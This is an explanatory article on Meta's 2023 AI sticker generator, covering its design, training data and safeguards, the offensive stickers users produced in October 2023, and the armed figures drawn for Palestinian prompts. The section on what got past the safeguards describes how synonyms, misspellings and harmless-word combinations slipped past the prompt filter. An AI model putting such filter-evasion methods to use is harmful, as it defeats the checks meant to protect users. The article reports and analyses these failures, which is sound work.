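# Meta's AI sticker generator: the offensive stickers of October 2023 and the armed-children results for Palestinian prompts

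## How Meta's sticker generator worked and how it was meant to be kept safe

Meta's AI stickers are small cartoon images that a user makes by typing a description and then sends in a chat. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, announced them on 27 September 2023 at Connect, its annual product conference, together with a chat assistant and chatbot characters. These were its first consumer products built on generative AI, which produces new text or images. The Decoder's *The Internet is already having "fun" with Meta's generative AI stickers* reported that offensive stickers got past the safeguards within days. A second controversy followed in November over guns in stickers of Palestinians.

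Meta gradually opened the feature to "select English-language users" in WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and Facebook Stories over the following month, according to its *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices*. 91mobiles' *AI strikers on WhatsApp details* explained that WhatsApp users opened a chat, chose "Create" and typed a description in English, called a prompt. The app returned up to four stickers, and the user could send one or change the prompt and try again.

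The sticker generator used two of Meta's models. Llama 2, a language model, handled the text, and Emu, short for "Expressive Media Universe" (Meta, 2023), drew the pictures. Meta launched a newer image model, Muse Image, in July 2026. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) described complaints about its use of people's likenesses.

Meta warned from the start, in *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly*, that its models "could return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs" and might exacerbate stereotypes learned from their training data. A notice inside the product repeated the first warning. Meta also published a short explanation of its image tools, *AI systems that generate images* (2023), which states that generative AI may produce offensive images.

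### From a prompt to a sticker

Meta's researchers published the design of a sticker version of Emu in November 2023, about two months after the launch. The evidence that users had this same model is good but indirect. In *Animated Stickers* (February 2024), Yan, Zhang and colleagues presented a Meta system that animates stickers. They took their still images from the published sticker model and reported that the animated version was already in public testing. The published design was therefore close to the one in the product, though the version in use in October and November 2023 may have differed in ways Meta has not described.

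In the published design, an optional first step uses a small language model to rewrite the user's prompt. The model has 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In Meta's example, it turns the single word "love" into a puppy holding a heart. Rewriting is meant to add variety, because a one-word prompt tends to produce four nearly identical pictures. Human judges compared sets of stickers made with and without rewriting, and found the rewritten set more varied 67% of the time and less varied 19% of the time. When this step is on, the image model receives the rewritten prompt instead of the user's own words, which matters to anyone trying to explain a strange sticker.

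Next, programs called text encoders turn the words into lists of numbers. Emu uses two. One of them, CLIP, was trained on images paired with captions, so its numbers for a phrase are close to its numbers for pictures that fit the phrase.

The drawing itself is the work of a latent diffusion model. "Latent" refers to a compressed form of the image. A program called an autoencoder shrinks a picture to a compact grid of numbers and can rebuild the picture from the grid. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, describe a grid with 64 times fewer positions than the image has pixels. Each position holds 16 numbers instead of the customary four, because four lost too much fine detail. "Diffusion" refers to the way the model learns. During training, the computer takes the latent of a real image, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to get a spoiled version $z_t$, and asks a network to work out what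 noise went in. The network also sees the encoded caption $c$, and training adjusts it to make this error small:

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess and $t$ marks how much noise there is. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. The prompt takes the place of the caption and guides every step.

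Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce different pictures on different tries, as Meta told users. One try is therefore weak evidence of how the system usually behaves. The model also has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. "A nurse" does not specify a sex, an age or a skin color, but the picture needs all three, so the model fills them in based on what went with the word "nurse" in its training captions.

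The model draws the sticker's subject in the middle of a plain background. Yan and colleagues describe the last step, in which the system makes that background transparent so that the figure appears to sit directly in the chat.

### What the model learned from

Dai and colleagues trained Emu in two stages, the first much larger than the second. The first stage used 1.1 billion images with captions, some of which came from Meta's own users. In *Privacy Matters*, Meta product director Clark (2023) confirmed that the training data for the new features included public Facebook and Instagram posts, photos among them, but not private posts. In Reuters' *Meta's new AI assistant trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts*, a spokesperson said that Emu specifically was trained on those public posts.

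The second stage was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case to make its images more beautiful. Automatic filters cut a pool of billions of images to 200,000, partly using signals such as the number of likes. General annotators reduced it to 20,000, and photography specialists picked the final 2,000. Fine-tuning on this small set made a large difference. On one standard set of prompts, people preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the earlier version's 82.9% of the time.

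Dai and colleagues describe this kind of fine-tuning as restricting the output to a more attractive subset of what the model could already draw. It does not replace what the model learned earlier, and they caution that problems from the first stage, such as objects the model never learned to draw properly, may persist. The same reasoning applies to associations the model learned too strongly, since training on 2,000 attractive photographs does little to remove them.

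Turning Emu into a sticker model took three more sets of data. The largest held 21 million image-text pairs, gathered by hashtag, and taught the model what stickers look like in general. For the second set, the researchers had this partly trained model generate stickers for roughly 26,000 prompts, and human raters kept the ones that looked good and matched the prompt, about 14,700 images. For the third, designers chose 4,235 more generated images for their style. The researchers trained the final version on the second and third sets together, using the raters' choices for the earliest denoising steps, the ones nearest to pure noise, and the designers' choices for the rest.

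Most of this worked. The comparison was with Emu itself, given extra words in the prompt that asked for a sticker style:

| Version | Prompt alignment | Visual quality | Variety | Distance from target style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu with style words in the prompt | 76% | 65.2% | 0.469 | 168 |
| After the 21 million hashtag pairs | 82.4% | not rated | 0.696 | 797 |
| After the raters' set as well | 91.1% | not rated | 0.570 | 374 |
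| Final version, raters' and designers' sets together | 88.3% | 74.3% | 0.541 | 291 |

The percentages are the share of stickers that passed human review. For prompt alignment, reviewers looked at ten stickers for each of 300 deliberately hard prompts and checked the subject, the number of things, the face and emotion, the action and the body parts. For visual quality, they checked two stickers for each of 750 prompts against nine criteria, including color, line work and faces. Variety is a computed difference between two stickers from the same prompt, so higher is better. Lower is better in the last column, where plain Emu has an unfair advantage because the reference images came from it.

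The researchers reported no tests for safety or bias, and their appendix adds only sample images and details of the training data. The review questions were also unlikely to reveal such problems by accident. A reviewer could mark a sticker down for a missing subject or a sixth finger, but the list had no item for objects the prompt hadn't requested. The raters' prompts referred to people only by general nouns and occupations, so the scores don't show how the model drew people of a particular nationality or religion.

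The raters' and designers' sets both consisted of pictures that Emu or its sticker version had drawn. If the model already tended to draw some group in a certain way, selecting pictures for looks and accuracy might not have removed that tendency, and a well-drawn stereotype could have gone back into the training data.

### Meta's safeguards

Meta described its protections in *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a September 2023 report that covers its chatbots and image tools together. Much of the detail concerns the chatbots, and it is often unclear how far a given measure applied to stickers.

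The earliest protection was the choice of training data. Meta described filtering this data for privacy, by leaving out websites that commonly share personal information, such as LinkedIn. Dai and colleagues do describe a filter for offensive content, but as part of the search for the 2,000 beautiful images. They describe no such filter for the larger set of 1.1 billion, and say only that their work on fairness and safety began with "balanced dataset construction". This gives little reason for confidence, because the model learned nearly all its associations from the larger set.

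Fine-tuning came next. Meta reported that people had labeled generated images for visual quality, safety and potential bias, and that it had used those labels to steer its image models. This is the report's most direct claim that anyone checked the pictures themselves for bias, but Meta did not publish how many images people labeled, which groups or subjects they covered, or how much the results improved. The published criteria for the sticker raters were quality and agreement with the prompt.

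Meta also used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce bad results. Dai and colleagues wrote that they had spent "multiple hours" red teaming Emu, the image model. The "thousands of hours" that Meta advertised at the launch went into its conversational AIs, meaning the assistant and the chatbot characters, so that figure is not evidence that anyone tested stickers at length. Meta may have done sticker-specific testing that it didn't report, but "multiple hours" is the only published figure for the image model.

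Meta said the tests covered subjects such as criminal planning, human trafficking, controlled substances, sexually explicit content, unqualified health or financial advice, and privacy violations. Most of these are things a chatbot might help with or say. The list does not include weapons or the portrayal of national, ethnic or religious groups, but Meta presented it as a set of examples, so it may be incomplete.

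After a user typed a prompt, a prompt filter checked it and could refuse it before any image was made. In the steps Meta published, safety mechanisms search the prompt for "harmful, offensive or inappropriate words" before the model generates an image. A prompt filter can be a fixed set of rules or a classifier, a program trained to sort content into categories such as allowed and forbidden. A crude filter can stop a request whose wording is obviously obscene. It has much more difficulty when harmless words combine into an offensive request, and nothing in a neutral prompt would trigger it, even if the resulting image is offensive.

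For neutral prompts, Meta also had a technique called prompt rewriting, which adds to or changes the user's words before they reach the image model. The puppy with the heart is another example of rewriting, but there the purpose is variety. Meta gave the example of the prompt "nurse", for which a model may draw only women. The system can instead alternate between "nurse, male" and "nurse, female", so that users see both. This is a sensible repair and easy to apply, but developers must first notice each stereotype and name the missing alternative. It is also less clear what word to add when the problem is that a picture contains something it should not, rather than that something is missing.

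Meta was fairly open about the limits of its work on bias in generative AI, which it called a new area of research. It described a balance between fair representation and the user's creative control, and a conflict with privacy, because checking for bias can require sensitive data about people's backgrounds. Its examples of bias were about gender and skin tone.

A possible last check was the output classifier, which inspects a finished image and can withhold it. In principle, this is the most useful protection against a bad picture from a harmless prompt, because it checks the picture itself. Meta reported using such classifiers with its image models and said the models might refuse some requests as a result. In its public explanation of the image tools, Meta wrote only that additional safety measures "may be applied" at this stage. Neither document gives the classifier's error rate or lists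 what it checked for, which matters because a classifier that checks only for nudity, for instance, will pass a fully clothed child holding a rifle.

Meta gave less technical attention to copyrighted characters. When Reuters asked what the company had done to prevent its tools from reproducing them, a spokesperson pointed to new terms of service that barred users from infringing intellectual property. Those terms restrict users but do not prevent the model from drawing Mickey Mouse. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the assistant was barred from generating photorealistic images of public figures, but that restriction would not cover cartoon stickers.

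Meta relied on the same property when it decided how to label AI images. It would put a visible marker on pictures from its assistant and editing tools but not on stickers, because it considered stickers unlikely to be mistaken for real images. That seems right, but stickers can do harm even when they don't deceive anyone.

Meta relied on users to catch what these checks missed. They could report a sticker from inside the app, and Meta promised to have people review the reports and to use the findings in further training. Outside security researchers could also submit problems through the company's bug bounty program, which pays for reports of flaws. Such reports can improve a system over time, but someone has to see an offensive sticker before they can report it.

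## October 2023: violent and lewd stickers of famous characters

Gaps in these safeguards showed up within three days. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies at Curtin University, wanted to check Meta's assurance that it was introducing its AI features slowly and with safeguards. In *Some Concerns about Meta's New 'AI Experiences'*, he described trying the sticker generator on Instagram from Australia, and one of the screenshots is dated 30 September 2023.

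Some of Leaver's results were encouraging. "Professor" returned people of different sexes and ethnicities, whereas most image generators had at first drawn elderly white men in glasses. The results for "lecturer" and "teacher in classroom" were just as varied. This is consistent with the prompt rewriting Meta had described for "nurse", though Leaver could see only the stickers, not the text sent to the image model.

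He then tried prompts that named weapons. "Panda with a gun" returned armed pandas. "Child with a gun" returned only a warning that the description might not follow Meta's Community Guidelines, its rules on what people may post. But "child with a grenade" produced stickers, and several of them showed a child holding a gun.

Leaver published these results on Sunday 1 October. The wider public learned of the stickers two days later, when Pier-Olivier Desbiens, a 3D artist and illustrator in Montreal, posted a batch from Facebook Messenger on X, formerly Twitter. The Independent's *Facebook's new AI sticker tool generates 'completely unhinged' images* listed four of the prompts: "Waluigi rifle", "child soldier", "Karl Marx large breasts" and "Trudeau buttocks". The generator produced stickers for all four, including images of Waluigi, a Nintendo character, holding a rifle and Justin Trudeau,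 then prime minister of Canada, nude and bending over.

Thalen's *People are trolling Meta's new AI-generated stickers* described more stickers from the thread, including Elmo from *Sesame Street* with a knife, Pope Francis with an automatic weapon and Mickey Mouse on a toilet. Desbiens joked that Disney had surely approved the Mickey Mouse sticker. The thread had more than two million views by 5 October, according to Business Insider's *People are figuring out ways to generate inappropriate images* (2023), and other users were adding their own stickers. One showed Hillary Clinton in jail, and another merged the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, with Winnie the Pooh, a comparison Xi's critics use to insult him.

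### What got past the safeguards

Reporters who had the feature then ran their own tests. Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Stickers Are Already Causing Trouble* reported that the prompt "school shooting" returned several children holding guns, but the filter blocked a longer version that added the words "mass murder".

The prompt filter was evidently more than a list of banned words. Leaver found that it accepted "gun" and "shoot" alone, and that it allowed a panda with a gun but blocked a child with one. Somebody at Meta must therefore have thought about armed children. But the filter blocked only certain wordings and allowed "child soldier", the ordinary term for an armed child. Several outlets also reported that misspellings and roundabout descriptions got past it.

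Meta may have been patching the filter as complaints came in. Prompts containing "large breasts" worked for Leaver on Instagram and for Desbiens on Messenger. The tool later refused a Gizmodo prompt containing the same two words, and Instagram was rejecting the word "breasts" when The Mary Sue published *Instagram's New AI Stickers Are a Lewd, Controversial Mess* that month. Meta most likely added the word to the filter in between. If so, the fix was narrow, because Gizmodo still got its sticker with a synonym.

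Meta's output classifiers were also supposed to inspect the finished picture, whatever the prompt said. If they had checked for armed children, they should have blocked the stickers from "child with a grenade" for the same reason that the filter blocked "child with a gun". Meta may have run no such check on stickers, run one that checked for other things, or run one that often missed armed children. The tests can't show which.

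They also can't show how often the generator failed, because people post the stickers that shock them and none of the testers counted the attempts that produced nothing objectionable. But three testers got what looked like armed children from four prompts, so neither the filter nor any check on finished images reliably stopped such pictures. This evidence was public about a month before the Guardian reported an armed boy in the results for a Palestinian prompt.

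### Three separate complaints

Much of the coverage treated every bad sticker as the same kind of failure, but people were objecting to three different things.

Most of the famous examples, such as a busty Karl Marx, came from users who deliberately asked for something crude. Creative Bloq (2023) pointed out that people could already make lewd stickers from their own pictures, and that the surprise was that Meta's own tool would make them. The harm seems small when adults are joking with friends. It is harder to dismiss on apps with many young users, and Meta allowed people to use its generative AI features from the age of 13. The Mary Sue also found it easy to produce inflammatory images about Israel and Palestine, and worried that people could use them to harass activists and journalists.

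Another complaint was that users could make stickers of real people and of characters they didn't own. The Mary Sue objected that the tool could sexualize real women, who might feel violated even though a cartoon is not a photograph. Hyperallergic's *Meta's AI Sticker Generator Proves We Can't Be Trusted* described the cartoon look as somewhat reassuring, as Meta had when it left stickers unlabeled, but that look doesn't help someone whom a sticker humiliates. A ban on real people would also rule out political cartoons such as the one of Xi. OpenAI had accepted that restriction with its image generator DALL-E 3, which according to The Independent refused to depict both real people and violent content.

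Meta later faced a stronger version of this objection. In July 2026, its Muse Image feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture. Axios reported that the person received no notice and had to opt out to prevent it. Meta withdrew the feature within days and admitted that it had "missed the mark", according to Euronext's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

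The stickers of cartoon characters raised a copyright issue. The Decoder expected Disney to be displeased, but Disney, Nintendo and Sega did not immediately answer Business Insider's requests for comment. Meta's terms of service left responsibility for copyright to users, but film studios have since argued in court, against other companies, that the maker of an image generator is also liable. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. proceed against MiniMax, whose Hailuo AI draws close likenesses of their characters. The judge found it plausible both that MiniMax itself infringed and that it was responsible for infringement by others. Midjourney, another image generator, is trying to narrow a similar suit. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim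 Copyright Case* describes a dispute over the unsettled question of whether a recent Supreme Court ruling on internet providers also limits AI companies' liability.

The remaining complaint, that the generator added disturbing content users had not requested, matters most for what followed in November. Leaver's plainest example was the prompt "rifle", which returned several stickers that looked to him like children holding guns. Age is hard to judge in a small cartoon, so he may have misread some of them. In Gizmodo's tests, "guantanamo bay" returned a cartoon boy in an orange jumpsuit behind bars, and "pol pot" returned the Cambodian dictator on what seemed to be a throne of babies and skulls. Some grim imagery is fair for both subjects, but neither prompt mentioned children. The Verge's *Facebook's new AI-generated stickers are lewd, rude, and occasionally nude* (2023) noted that "World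 Trade Center" alone could also produce problematic images.

Hyperallergic's staff tested the generator for racial bias and found some. "Child labor" returned a Black girl in overalls among cotton plants, an image that recalls American slavery. "Human trafficking" returned only people of color. "Criminal" returned nine stickers, two of which showed Black and East Asian people in hoodies and surgical masks. This is weak evidence, since two out of nine might mean little. The results for the other two prompts are more troubling, although Hyperallergic reported no repeated trials that would show how typical they were. They also fit poorly with the article's headline, in which Hyperallergic blamed users, because the model determined the race of the people pictured even though users chose the grim topics.

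The stickers' accuracy also varied by subject. Leaver got a recognizable American flag, but his Australian flags had a random number of stars, and for New Zealand he got a kiwi bird with a kiwi fruit for a head. Two attempts at the Australian Aboriginal flag produced nothing like it. Iron Man and *Star Wars* stickers were very accurate. He concluded that Meta's tools were "incredibly US-centric". These errors are less shocking than a child with a rifle, but they suggest that the model was much worse at representing some peoples than others.

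### How many people had the tool

The reports differ on who could make stickers in early October. Vice's *Meta's Deranged AI-Generated Stickers Include Waluigi with a Gun, Child Soldiers* described a limited rollout in the United States, while Leaver wrote that the stickers were available globally.

Leaver was in Australia and Desbiens in Canada, so Leaver was right that the sticker feature worked outside the United States. Meta's launch announcement limited the chat assistant to the United States but offered stickers to select English-language users without naming a country. Vice may have confused the two products.

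The "global" release is best described as a partial one in several countries, and Meta did not disclose how many people had access. Vice's reporters lacked the feature and could not repeat Desbiens's results, while some of Hyperallergic's staff had it on Instagram. *Facebook's AI-generated stickers allow users to make all kinds of lewd images*, from the Canadian site MobileSyrup, noted that the stickers were available on Messenger but had not yet appeared for the site's staff on WhatsApp. Know Your Meme's *Facebook Adds AI Stickers for Some Users* relayed reports that some people had lost access after the thread spread, but said it was unclear whether Meta was withdrawing the feature or just rotating the test among users. Access later became general, and Meta's *Parent's Guide to Generative AI* describes AI stickers as open to anyone.

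### Criticism, amusement and Meta's reply

Desbiens saw the stickers as typical of an industry that was "pushing out stuff too quickly to chase trends". In objections that Vice printed at length, the artist also criticized companies for training image models on artists' work without paying for it, and argued that the tools' real purpose was to hold down wages. Desbiens proposed union organizing as the remedy, with the recent gains of striking Hollywood writers as the model.

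The charge of haste is easy to support for "child soldier". The prompt is two words with no trickery, and anyone testing for violence involving children might be expected to try it. In a caption to its picture of these stickers, The Decoder said Meta's red team had not caught them. Testers may have found the problem and failed to get it fixed, but users would have received the same stickers.

Many people found the stickers funny. The Verge called the results "rather hilarious" and described the misuse as the kind of "tomfoolery" that usually follows the release of a new AI tool. It also defended Meta's approach, arguing that a small release lets a company correct abuse before the feature reaches everyone. Vice was astonished that so large a company had released a tool with so few guardrails, but it also found something so crude and easy to abuse "almost welcome" at a time when companies were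 trying to replace artists with AI. Meta was not unusually careless for that month. The Mary Sue thought Microsoft's Bing was further out of control, since its image tool had put SpongeBob into scenes of the September 11 attacks.

Amusement is a reasonable response to the Waluigi and Elmo stickers, but less so to the stickers that nobody had asked for, because a user who types "rifle" or "child labor" isn't necessarily making a joke. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news reports, and it was inconsistent about whether the stickers had caused harm. Its entry, *Meta's AI Sticker Tool Generates Offensive and Inappropriate Content Across Platforms*, lists Gizmodo's article as an incident, meaning that harm had occurred, and The Independent's article on the same stickers as a hazard, meaning that harm might occur.

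When VentureBeat asked about the stickers, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone repeated the launch post's warning about inaccurate or inappropriate outputs and its promise to keep improving the features as people used them and gave feedback. Vice and Hyperallergic received the same two sentences, which Meta had written before anyone complained. They were true, but did not explain why the filter had refused one armed child and accepted another, or what Meta would change. Hyperallergic followed up with a question about racial bias, and its article records no answer.

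Nick Clegg gave a similar answer about the chatbots in Bloomberg News' *Meta's Clegg Working to Prevent 'Inappropriate' Replies from New AI Chatbots* (14 October 2023). He said Meta could not guarantee that they would never produce something inappropriate, "but we can keep retraining it".

The company gave a fuller account on 25 October in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had sent it questions about chatbots on the day of the launch. Meta (2023) said that it was releasing its AI features in stages so that it could address concerns before giving more people access. It also said that it used sticker prompts to improve its models. If someone typed "dog", for example, Meta learned from which dog sticker the person picked. Those choices can teach a model what people like, but they are a poor way to detect offensive pictures, since the person may pick another sticker or none without saying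 why.

Markey had also asked whether Meta had tested its chatbots for discrimination by race, nationality and other characteristics, and which tests it had used. Meta listed its general safety measures and said it was "taking steps to help reduce potential bias", but did not name a test for discrimination.

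## November 2023: what prompts about Palestinians and Israelis returned

At the start of November 2023, a month after the child-soldier stickers, the Guardian reported that WhatsApp's sticker generator drew guns for users who typed "Palestine" or "Palestinian". A third prompt, describing a Muslim Palestinian boy, returned a child with a rifle. The newspaper's prompts about Israel returned no guns, even when they named the Israeli army.

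OECD's *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts*, an entry in the organization's incident monitor, lists more than 30 articles from 3 to 7 November. The outlets that described the stickers in detail repeated the Guardian's findings and reported no tests of their own, so the volume of coverage adds little to the evidence. Arab News' *WhatsApp's sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including 'Palestine'* (2023) dates the Guardian's discovery to Thursday 2 November. AIPressRoom's *WhatsApp's sticker AI is adding guns to prompts for Palestinian children*, a copy of The Verge's story, gives Friday as the day the newspaper reported it. Both are right if the Guardian ran its tests on Thursday and published the next day.

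### The prompts and the stickers

Two of the fullest accounts are NDTV's *WhatsApp's AI Shows Palestinian Children With Guns And Israelis With Books* and an article from the British newspaper Metro, which the website SACPA reposted. Between them they describe these results:

| Prompt | Stickers | Who saw them |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslim boy Palestinian" | Four children, one of them a boy with an AK-47-style rifle and a hat of a kind that Muslim men and boys often wear | The Guardian |
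| "Palestine" | A hand holding a gun | The Guardian |
| "Palestinian" | A man with a gun | A WhatsApp user, who shared screenshots |
| "Israel" | The Israeli flag and a man dancing | The Guardian |
| "Israeli boy" | Children smiling, playing football and reading | The Guardian |
| "Jewish boy Israeli" | Two boys with Star of David necklaces, one standing and one reading in a yarmulke | The Guardian |
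| "Israel army" and "Israeli defense forces" | People in uniform, most of them smiling, one on a camel and one praying between swords | The Guardian |

Because of the swords, the contrast holds only for guns, not for all weapons. The accounts also describe only one armed child. The other two Palestinian results were a man and a hand, but many headlines, including NDTV's, referred to "children" or "kids" with guns.

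Accounts differ on the exact wording of the first prompt. NDTV and Metro give it as "Muslim boy Palestine", Arab News as "Muslim boy Palestinian", and Mezha.Media's *WhatsApp AI creates an image of a boy with a gun* (2023) as "Muslim Palestinian boy". An image generator might return different results for each wording, so anyone trying to repeat the test would need the original phrase.

More importantly, the reports disagree about whether different users got the same results. NDTV and Metro wrote that they did. Mezha.Media wrote that the results varied from user to user, but that all three Palestinian prompts produced weapons in some form. Mezha.Media's account is more plausible, since every sticker starts from random noise and identical pictures would be surprising. It would also explain why Arab News describes the "Palestine" sticker as a man carrying what looked like an AK-47, while the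 others describe a hand.

### How much the tests can prove

The clearest way to show that a generator treats two groups differently is to use matched prompts, which are identical except for the group they name. The only matched pair in the accounts is "Palestine" and "Israel". "Muslim boy Palestinian" and "Jewish boy Israeli" differ in religion as well as nationality, so the rifle might have come from "Muslim", from "Palestinian" or from the combination. Trying "Muslim boy" alone would have helped to separate these possibilities, as would "Muslim boy Israeli", since Israel has a large Muslim minority. The accounts also include no "Palestinian boy" prompt to compare with "Israeli boy", and no Palestinian counterpart to the army prompts.

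The accounts also don't state how many times anyone entered each prompt or how many of the resulting stickers had no gun in them. WhatsApp returned at most four stickers at a time, too few to show how often a prompt produced guns.

As an illustration, suppose that "Israeli boy" returned four stickers without a gun, and that each image was independent of the others. If the generator really drew a gun in a share $p$ of its images for that prompt, the chance of seeing none in four would be $(1-p)^4$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

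$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

Four harmless stickers can't rule out a generator that draws Israeli boys with weapons about half the time. One rifle in four stickers is hardly more informative, since the standard exact method puts the true rate between 0.6% and 81%. If the generator treated both groups identically and a tester saw one gun among eight stickers, four for each group, there would be a 50% chance that the gun was in a Palestinian sticker.

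A proper comparison needs more images, though not an enormous number. Suppose the true rates were 25% for one group and 5% for the other. The usual formula for the number of images per group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 49$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 15%. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four stickers a try, 49 images means entering each prompt 13 times. One person could do that in an afternoon. The number would rise if stickers from the same try tended to resemble each other, because each try would then provide less new information.

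This calculation covers only one pair of prompts, and the Guardian's evidence includes more. Three Palestinian prompts produced guns, and five Israeli ones, counting the two army prompts separately, produced none. If all eight had been equally likely to produce a gun and three did, the chance that those three would be the Palestinian ones is 1 in 56. That figure overstates the evidence, because the "Palestinian" result came from a user who presumably shared the screenshot because it showed a gun. Without that result, the chance is 1 in 21. Testers may also have tried other prompts that nobody reported. Even so, chance looks like a poor explanation, particularly if several people got guns independently.

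The results for the army prompts are the most persuasive evidence. A rifle would be normal in a picture of a soldier, yet the generator drew Israeli soldiers without one but drew a Palestinian child with one. It's hard to see how selective reporting could explain this, because a journalist looking for a peaceful Israeli picture would not start with the army.

The tests support the claim that the generator put guns into stickers for neutral Palestinian prompts more than once. It probably did so more often than for Israeli prompts, but the tests don't show how much more often. Meta had something to fix regardless of what the generator drew for other children, because an armed child is a bad response to a prompt that only describes a boy's religion and nationality.

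Shahid (2023) noted in *WhatsApp's AI generates images of armed children for 'Palestine' prompts* that WhatsApp had opened the generator in only some countries by then. Most readers of the story therefore could not try the prompts themselves.

### Meta's reply

Meta did not dispute the results. Its spokesperson Kevin McAlister told the Guardian that the company was aware of the issue and addressing it, according to Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp AI Tool Displays Stickers Of Kids With Guns*. The rest of the quoted statement repeated the warning and promise Meta had given reporters in October. This answer was weaker in November because the users had typed the name of a place or a people, whereas many of the offensive stickers in October came from users who wanted something offensive. Meta did not explain why the new stickers showed guns.

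Some Meta employees had already reported the problem and escalated it inside the company, according to a single unnamed source cited by the Guardian. Retellings of the report don't say when, so it's unclear whether Meta had known about the fault for weeks while still rolling out the product or had hardly had time to act.

There is very little evidence of what Meta then changed. The closest thing to a report of a fix is the OECD monitor's automatic summary of an article in The Messenger, where the issue is described as "flagged and possibly fixed later". That is weak evidence, since the summary was written by software and is itself uncertain. McAlister didn't name a specific measure or deadline, and outsiders would have had to run the same prompts again to tell whether the guns were gone.

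The quickest way to remove the guns would be for the prompt filter to refuse the word "Palestinian", but that would also prevent Palestinians from making stickers of themselves. Checking the finished pictures for weapons would avoid this problem. Meta has not said which method it used, if either.

### The call for an investigation in Australia

Mehreen Faruqi, an Australian senator and deputy leader of the Greens, responded on 3 November in the Australian Greens' *Meta's racist depictions of gun-wielding Palestinian children needs urgent investigation*. She called on the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, to investigate how Meta's products portrayed Palestinians. She had recently questioned the commissioner in a Senate hearing about Meta's treatment of pro-Palestinian posts. Faruqi saw the stickers as an insight into the "racist and Islamophobic criteria being fed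 into the algorithm". The pictures alone can't establish that, because a model can pick up an association from its training data without anyone at the company writing a rule.

No investigation seems to have followed, though the only evidence is that a later hearing did not mention one. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, appeared before the same Senate committee on 13 February 2024. The transcript, the Australian Senate's *Environment and Communications Legislation Committee* (2024), records 75 minutes of questions to her office. Senators asked about videos of street fights, age checks for pornography, sexual deepfakes and a fine that X had refused to pay. Nobody mentioned the stickers or an inquiry into them. Faruqi is on the day's attendance list but did not speak in that session. Faruqi's office could have sent written questions, and the regulator could have made inquiries without announcing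 them.

In any case, the law limited what Inman Grant could do. RDA Riverina's *Government empowering Australians through a holistic approach to online safety*, a government statement from April 2023, acknowledged that the Online Safety Act gave the commissioner no specific powers over online hate or vilification. The complaint schemes she described to the committee dealt largely with intimate images, the bullying of children and the abuse of adults. Those schemes require a victim, and a cartoon of an invented boy doesn't have one. She could, however, demand information from companies, and had done so in June 2023 to question X about online hate. A similar notice to Meta might have revealed how the company tested its stickers.

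### Why the stickers caused such anger

Hamas had attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel was bombarding Gaza. Shahid put the death toll there at more than 9,000. A cartoon of a Palestinian boy as a gunman would be offensive at any time, but during that war it also suggested that Palestinian children were combatants.

Meta was already facing complaints that it suppressed posts sympathetic to Palestinians. Biddle (2023) reported in *Meta allegedly censors Gaza Hospital bombing image over nudity concerns* that Facebook and Instagram users could not share scenes from a devastated hospital in Gaza City. Other users suspected "shadow banning", in which a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without telling them. Shahid described sharp drops in views for accounts with millions of followers, and said Instagram hid comments with a Palestinian flag emoji. Three days before the Guardian's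 report, Human Rights Watch had asked the public for examples of censorship.

Meta denied that it was targeting a point of view. On 18 October it blamed the drop in views on a bug that had affected all Stories that re-shared other posts, and said this "had nothing to do with the subject matter". It also said that users were reporting more content during the conflict, so its systems might remove some harmless posts by mistake. Both explanations could be true, but users could not easily check them, and a bug that affects everyone still does the most damage to people trying to publicize a war. Meta was also under pressure to remove more content. Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, had written to Mark Zuckerberg in October telling him to take pro-Hamas posts off the company's platforms or risk breaking EU rules.

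The closest parallel to the stickers was an error in Instagram's automatic translation. The technology news site 404 Media reported in October on a TikTok user who had put the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic phrase for "praise be to God" in his Instagram profile. When he pressed "See translation", Instagram returned "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". When he removed the English word and the flag, Instagram correctly translated the Arabic as "Thank God". This comparison, which most of the sticker tests lacked, showed that the added text and emoji triggered the word "terrorists", but he removed both together and so couldn't tell which was responsible.

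Meta fixed the translation and told 404 Media, "We sincerely apologize that this happened." It attributed the error to a bug, according to Arab News' *Instagram issue apology for labeling some Palestinian user-profiles as 'terrorist'* (2023). 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box* reported that Meta had still not explained the cause six days after the apology. Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thought the association must have appeared somewhere in the translation model's training data. He and his colleague Aliya Bhatia stressed that outsiders could not be certain, because Meta did not disclose which model it used. Bhatia's larger complaint was that Meta kept releasing models whose glitches disproportionately affected the same users.

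Some later coverage confused the sticker results with the translation error. In headlines listed by the OECD monitor, DNA India reported that WhatsApp had apologized for the Palestinian stickers, and Jagran reported that Meta had called the sticker results "a glitch". The apology and the word "glitch" were both about the translation error. NDTV and Free Press Journal distinguish the two errors, and McAlister's statement about the stickers contains no apology.

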